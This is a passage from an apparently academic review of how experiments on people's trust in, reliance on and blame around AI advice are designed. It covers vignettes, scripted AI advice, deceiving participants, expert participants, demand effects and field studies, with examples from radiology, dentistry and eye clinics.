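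On this reasoning, vignettes should predict whom observers blame better than they predict whether patients will go along with a treatment or radiologists will follow an AI. A juror's verdict resembles the Swiss vote, since jurors judge a described case and bear none of the consequences. However, neither study involved AI, and a trial gives jurors far more to consider than a leaflet gives voters.

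### Labels, scripts and working systems

Experiments also differ in how much AI they contain. *A taxonomy of AI experiments* (Alekseev and Strobel, 2026) distinguishes four types, based mainly on whether researchers developed the AI only for the study. The table applies this scheme to example experiments, all but the last of which were described earlier.

| Type | The AI | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
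|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Only a label | Vignettes about a car crash | Can describe almost any situation cheaply | Participants have no AI to react to |
| Stylised | Works, but built for the study | Forecasts of students' success | Researchers control what it does | Unlike the systems people know |
| Quasi-natural | An existing system in a controlled setting | GPT-4.5 arguing for an answer | Realistic AI | Less control |
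| Natural | An existing system where people normally use it | A company testing recommendations on its customers | Realistic AI and setting | Narrow and hard to repeat |

Alekseev and Strobel do not rank the types, because the best choice depends on the question. Sometimes a label is the best choice. In two experiments on financial markets, researchers told participants that algorithms might be trading alongside them, although none were. Real algorithms would have directly affected prices, so only the label could isolate the effect of believing they might be present. The same reasoning applies when researchers ask whether observers blame a doctor differently because the adviser was an AI.

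Scripted advice, like the scores in the mammography experiment, falls between the types. No AI produces the advice, so "AI" is still a label, but participants can follow or reject it. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) describes a typical script. Over eight trials, the simulated AI suggested the best target five times, a middling one twice and the worst one once. Counting the middling suggestions as half right gives an accuracy of (5 + 1 + 0) / 8 = 75%. Raees and Papangelis found simulated systems in seven of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance they reviewed.

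Scripts let researchers study rare errors. If a working AI is wrong in 1% of cases, a participant has about an 8% chance (1 − 0.99⁸) of seeing at least one error in eight trials, so only about 15 of 200 participants would see one. A script can show all 200 an error at the same point.

Participants in simulated tasks encounter AI errors far more often than they might at work. If they can recognise the errors, they may become cautious within minutes of using an AI that is wrong a quarter of the time. By contrast, a radiologist who sees one AI error in 100 scans may stop looking for errors. Simulated tasks could therefore underestimate automation bias in workplaces with accurate systems.

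### Is it acceptable to deceive participants?

Experimental economists do not publish studies that lie to participants, but psychologists and researchers in human–computer interaction often accept deception. In a critical blog post, *The AI behind the curtain*, Collins (2026) gives two reasons for the economists' rule. People who suspect a trick behave differently, and people who learn of one afterwards may distrust the next study they join. Many researchers recruit from the same online platforms, so one team's deception can spoil another team's data.

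Some studies also mislead participants about how accurate the AI is. In an anchoring experiment that Collins criticises, participants were told that an AI was 85% accurate. The researchers had selected practice cases to match that figure, but in the main task the AI's advice was right only 58.3% of the time. Collins argues that following the advice was a reasonable response to what participants had been told, not a bias.

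The objection also applies in part to the mammography experiment, because ten correct suggestions in a row gave the radiologists some reason to rely on the system. But they also had the images, so their later errors are still evidence that a plausible suggestion can override what a radiologist could have seen in them.

Even when researchers tell the truth about an algorithm, participants may imagine something other than what was used. Logg and colleagues truthfully described an average of people's guesses as the output of an algorithm. Collins doubts that participants pictured anything so simple, especially when the algorithm judged how attractive someone would find a stranger from a written description.

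Language models have made it much easier to give participants a working AI, and Collins considers technical difficulty a weaker excuse for faking one than it used to be. Researchers have less control over what a real AI does, however. As a compromise, they could run a real system on many cases beforehand, select a set that includes some it got wrong, and tell participants how often it is wrong in that set. They would then know when each error was coming without having invented any.

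### Novices, experts and real work

Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested lay participants, and about 45% used tasks unrelated to participants' expertise. Experts may notice what an experiment leaves out. In *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*, Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025) asked ten dental specialists to diagnose mouth lesions from photographs with the help of a working AI, which classified each lesion as cancer, an ulcer or an injury. The researchers set out to compare two interfaces but learned more from the specialists' complaints about the task.

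One senior clinician said, "We don't actually work this way", explaining that a diagnosis also depends on whether the patient smokes, wears braces or is old. The specialists said they would consult an AI mainly in difficult cases, not for one image after another. They also cared about how confident they were and how much harm a mistake would do, among other things that an accuracy score doesn't measure.

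These differences affect reliance. Someone who judges a long series of images without a break may become complacent, and Turchi and colleagues cite research suggesting that common study designs encourage over-reliance for this reason. A dentist who consults the AI only about a puzzling lesion will probably examine its answer more closely. But this dentist is also unsure, and participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were most easily persuaded when unsure. An artificial pace could therefore lead experiments to overstate or understate reliance.

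The specialists gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.10 with one interface and 0.14 with the other, well below the average of 0.39 in the pooled studies of advice. This is at most a hint that experts rely less on advice about their own work, because the sample was only ten people and the task was of a different kind.

Recruiting professionals does not by itself ensure that results hold outside the experiment. The German employers were professionals judging familiar applications, and their answers still did not match their actual decisions. The reason may be that experiments lack serious consequences. A participant who accepts a wrong diagnosis loses a small bonus at most, while a radiologist may harm a patient and be sued. Payments for accuracy encourage effort but don't reproduce the fear of those outcomes, which may be why incentives had no consistent effect in the pooled studies.

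### What the scenario gives away

Participants may guess what a study is about, especially if they see several versions, and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. To prevent this, Schaffernak and colleagues kept each participant in one condition throughout and used no labels or bold type to draw attention to the AI's role. This lack of emphasis may be one reason so many participants misremembered how the doctor had used the AI.

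A scenario can also contain the answer to a later question, as Liu and Li's vignettes did for their questions about control. A vignette could replace the statement that a radiologist "had little opportunity to check the AI" with facts, such as 30 seconds for each scan and no access to earlier images, and let participants judge how much control the radiologist had.

Survey questions can also suggest ideas that participants would not have raised themselves. In the first study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 75% of participants rated the chatbot as conscious on a scale, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when they explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not. Asking how responsible an AI was may similarly produce ratings from people who would never have thought of blaming software. Before asking for ratings, researchers could ask "Who, if anyone, was at fault?"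 and count how many participants name the AI.

Most responsibility scenarios begin with harm, such as a crash or a death, so the hindsight bias that affects mock jurors can affect any observer. Most trust scenarios end before anyone knows whether the decision was right. If patients distrust a doctor who uses an AI's diagnosis, they would not necessarily blame that doctor more after a mistake, because they would then be judging with different information.

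Whether hindsight is a flaw depends on the purpose of the experiment. Real jurors also know the outcome of the decision they are judging, so a study meant to predict their verdicts should tell participants the outcome. A hospital that wants to know whether people consider a procedure reasonable needs their opinion before anything goes wrong. Researchers could reveal the outcome to a random half of the participants and measure how much knowing it changes people's judgements.

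### Which findings age fastest

Participants who read "AI" in a vignette fill in the details from what they know at the time. If a vignette says that an algorithm assessed a written description, Collins thinks readers in 2026 would picture software that analyses text, but readers in 2019 might not have. Participants judged the first chemotherapy vignettes in March 2020 and the Berlin advisers in 2020 and 2021. AI systems in late 2026 are far more capable, and many more people have used one.

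This most threatens general comparisons between an AI and a human that don't tell participants how good either is. Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation both depend on how well participants assume each performs. The bank scenarios are vulnerable for a similar reason. Participants assigned the employee more responsibility partly because they thought the AI had little freedom, and they may not think that of systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

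Patients' preferences could reverse if they come to believe that the AI is usually better than the doctor. Participants in the eye-clinic experiments worried that a hurried doctor would pass on the AI's mistakes, but patients may then worry more about a doctor who overrules the AI. Jurors might also become harsher towards doctors who do this, although the penalty for overruling the AI was smaller in the 2023 chemotherapy ratings than in those from 2020.

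Findings about what the human could have done should remain valid for longer. Observers held the nurse much less responsible when she had no control over the triage system, and this effect does not depend much on how capable the system is. Automation bias has also appeared with technologies as different as a simple flight aid and scripted mammogram scores, though its size may change as errors become rarer.

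Using a real AI does not solve the problem, because the results may apply only to that model. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and Collins complains that many ChatGPT experiments are out of date by the time they are published. Scripted advice has an advantage here, because a result about advice that is wrong a quarter of the time still applies to such advice, whatever system produces it. Vignettes could gain the same advantage by stating the AI's accuracy and varying it.

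### Better experiments

*What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) gives the usual argument for vignettes, which is that they let researchers vary details systematically and examine situations too complicated or unethical to stage. Field experiments also raise ethical problems, since the German employers spent time on applicants who did not exist. It therefore makes sense to address the weaknesses of vignettes and to check their results against behaviour where possible.

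Some improvements concern the text of the scenarios. Using several scenarios, as in the four eye consultations, guards against a result that depends on one unusual story. Varying features separately shows which one matters, which is not possible when several change together, as in Liu and Li's scenarios. Schaffernak and colleagues also developed their vignettes with ophthalmologists. After testing them on 380 people, they added detail and pictures, and participants in the first main study rated the scenarios' realism between 5.50 and 5.62 out of 7.

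Preregistration makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the one that worked, but a preregistered vignette can still be artificial. The eye-clinic experiments, the Berlin tasks and the study of selfish choices made with the AI system Delphi were all preregistered, and each had several hundred participants. Collins is therefore too harsh on the best work described here when comparing research on people and AI with psychology around 2005, with its small samples, lack of preregistration and unpublished data.

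Readers also need enough information to judge a vignette study. Hillen, Visser and colleagues (2025), in *Development of GROVE*, present a reporting guideline for vignette experiments in healthcare. It has six criteria:

1. the reasons for using vignettes
2. their content
3. the outcomes measured
4. the validity and realism of the vignettes
5. the participants
6. the accessibility of the study's materials and data

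GROVE's criterion on content has five parts: the healthcare scenario, what the researchers varied and kept constant, how they presented the vignettes, which experts helped, and how they tested the vignettes in advance. GROVE makes an experiment's weaknesses easier to find, though it cannot fix them. Researchers who write vignettes about judges or drivers could also follow most of it.

Field studies are the best way to check how people behave outside the experiment. *Estimating the Impact of “Humanizing” Customer Service Chatbots* describes one at an American clothing retailer where customers used a chatbot to sell back used clothes. The researchers randomly varied how human-like the chatbot was and recorded whether customers completed the sale. A hospital could randomly assign its radiologists to see the AI's output before or after their own first reading, and compare the two groups' errors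 and their patients' trust.

Responsibility is harder to study in the field, because serious errors are rare and researchers cannot ethically cause them. Researchers could survey patients and staff after real mistakes that did no lasting harm, such as a false alarm that led to an unnecessary scan. They could not randomly vary the details of these incidents, but they could write a vignette about the same incident and test whether its readers blame the same people as the patients and staff did.
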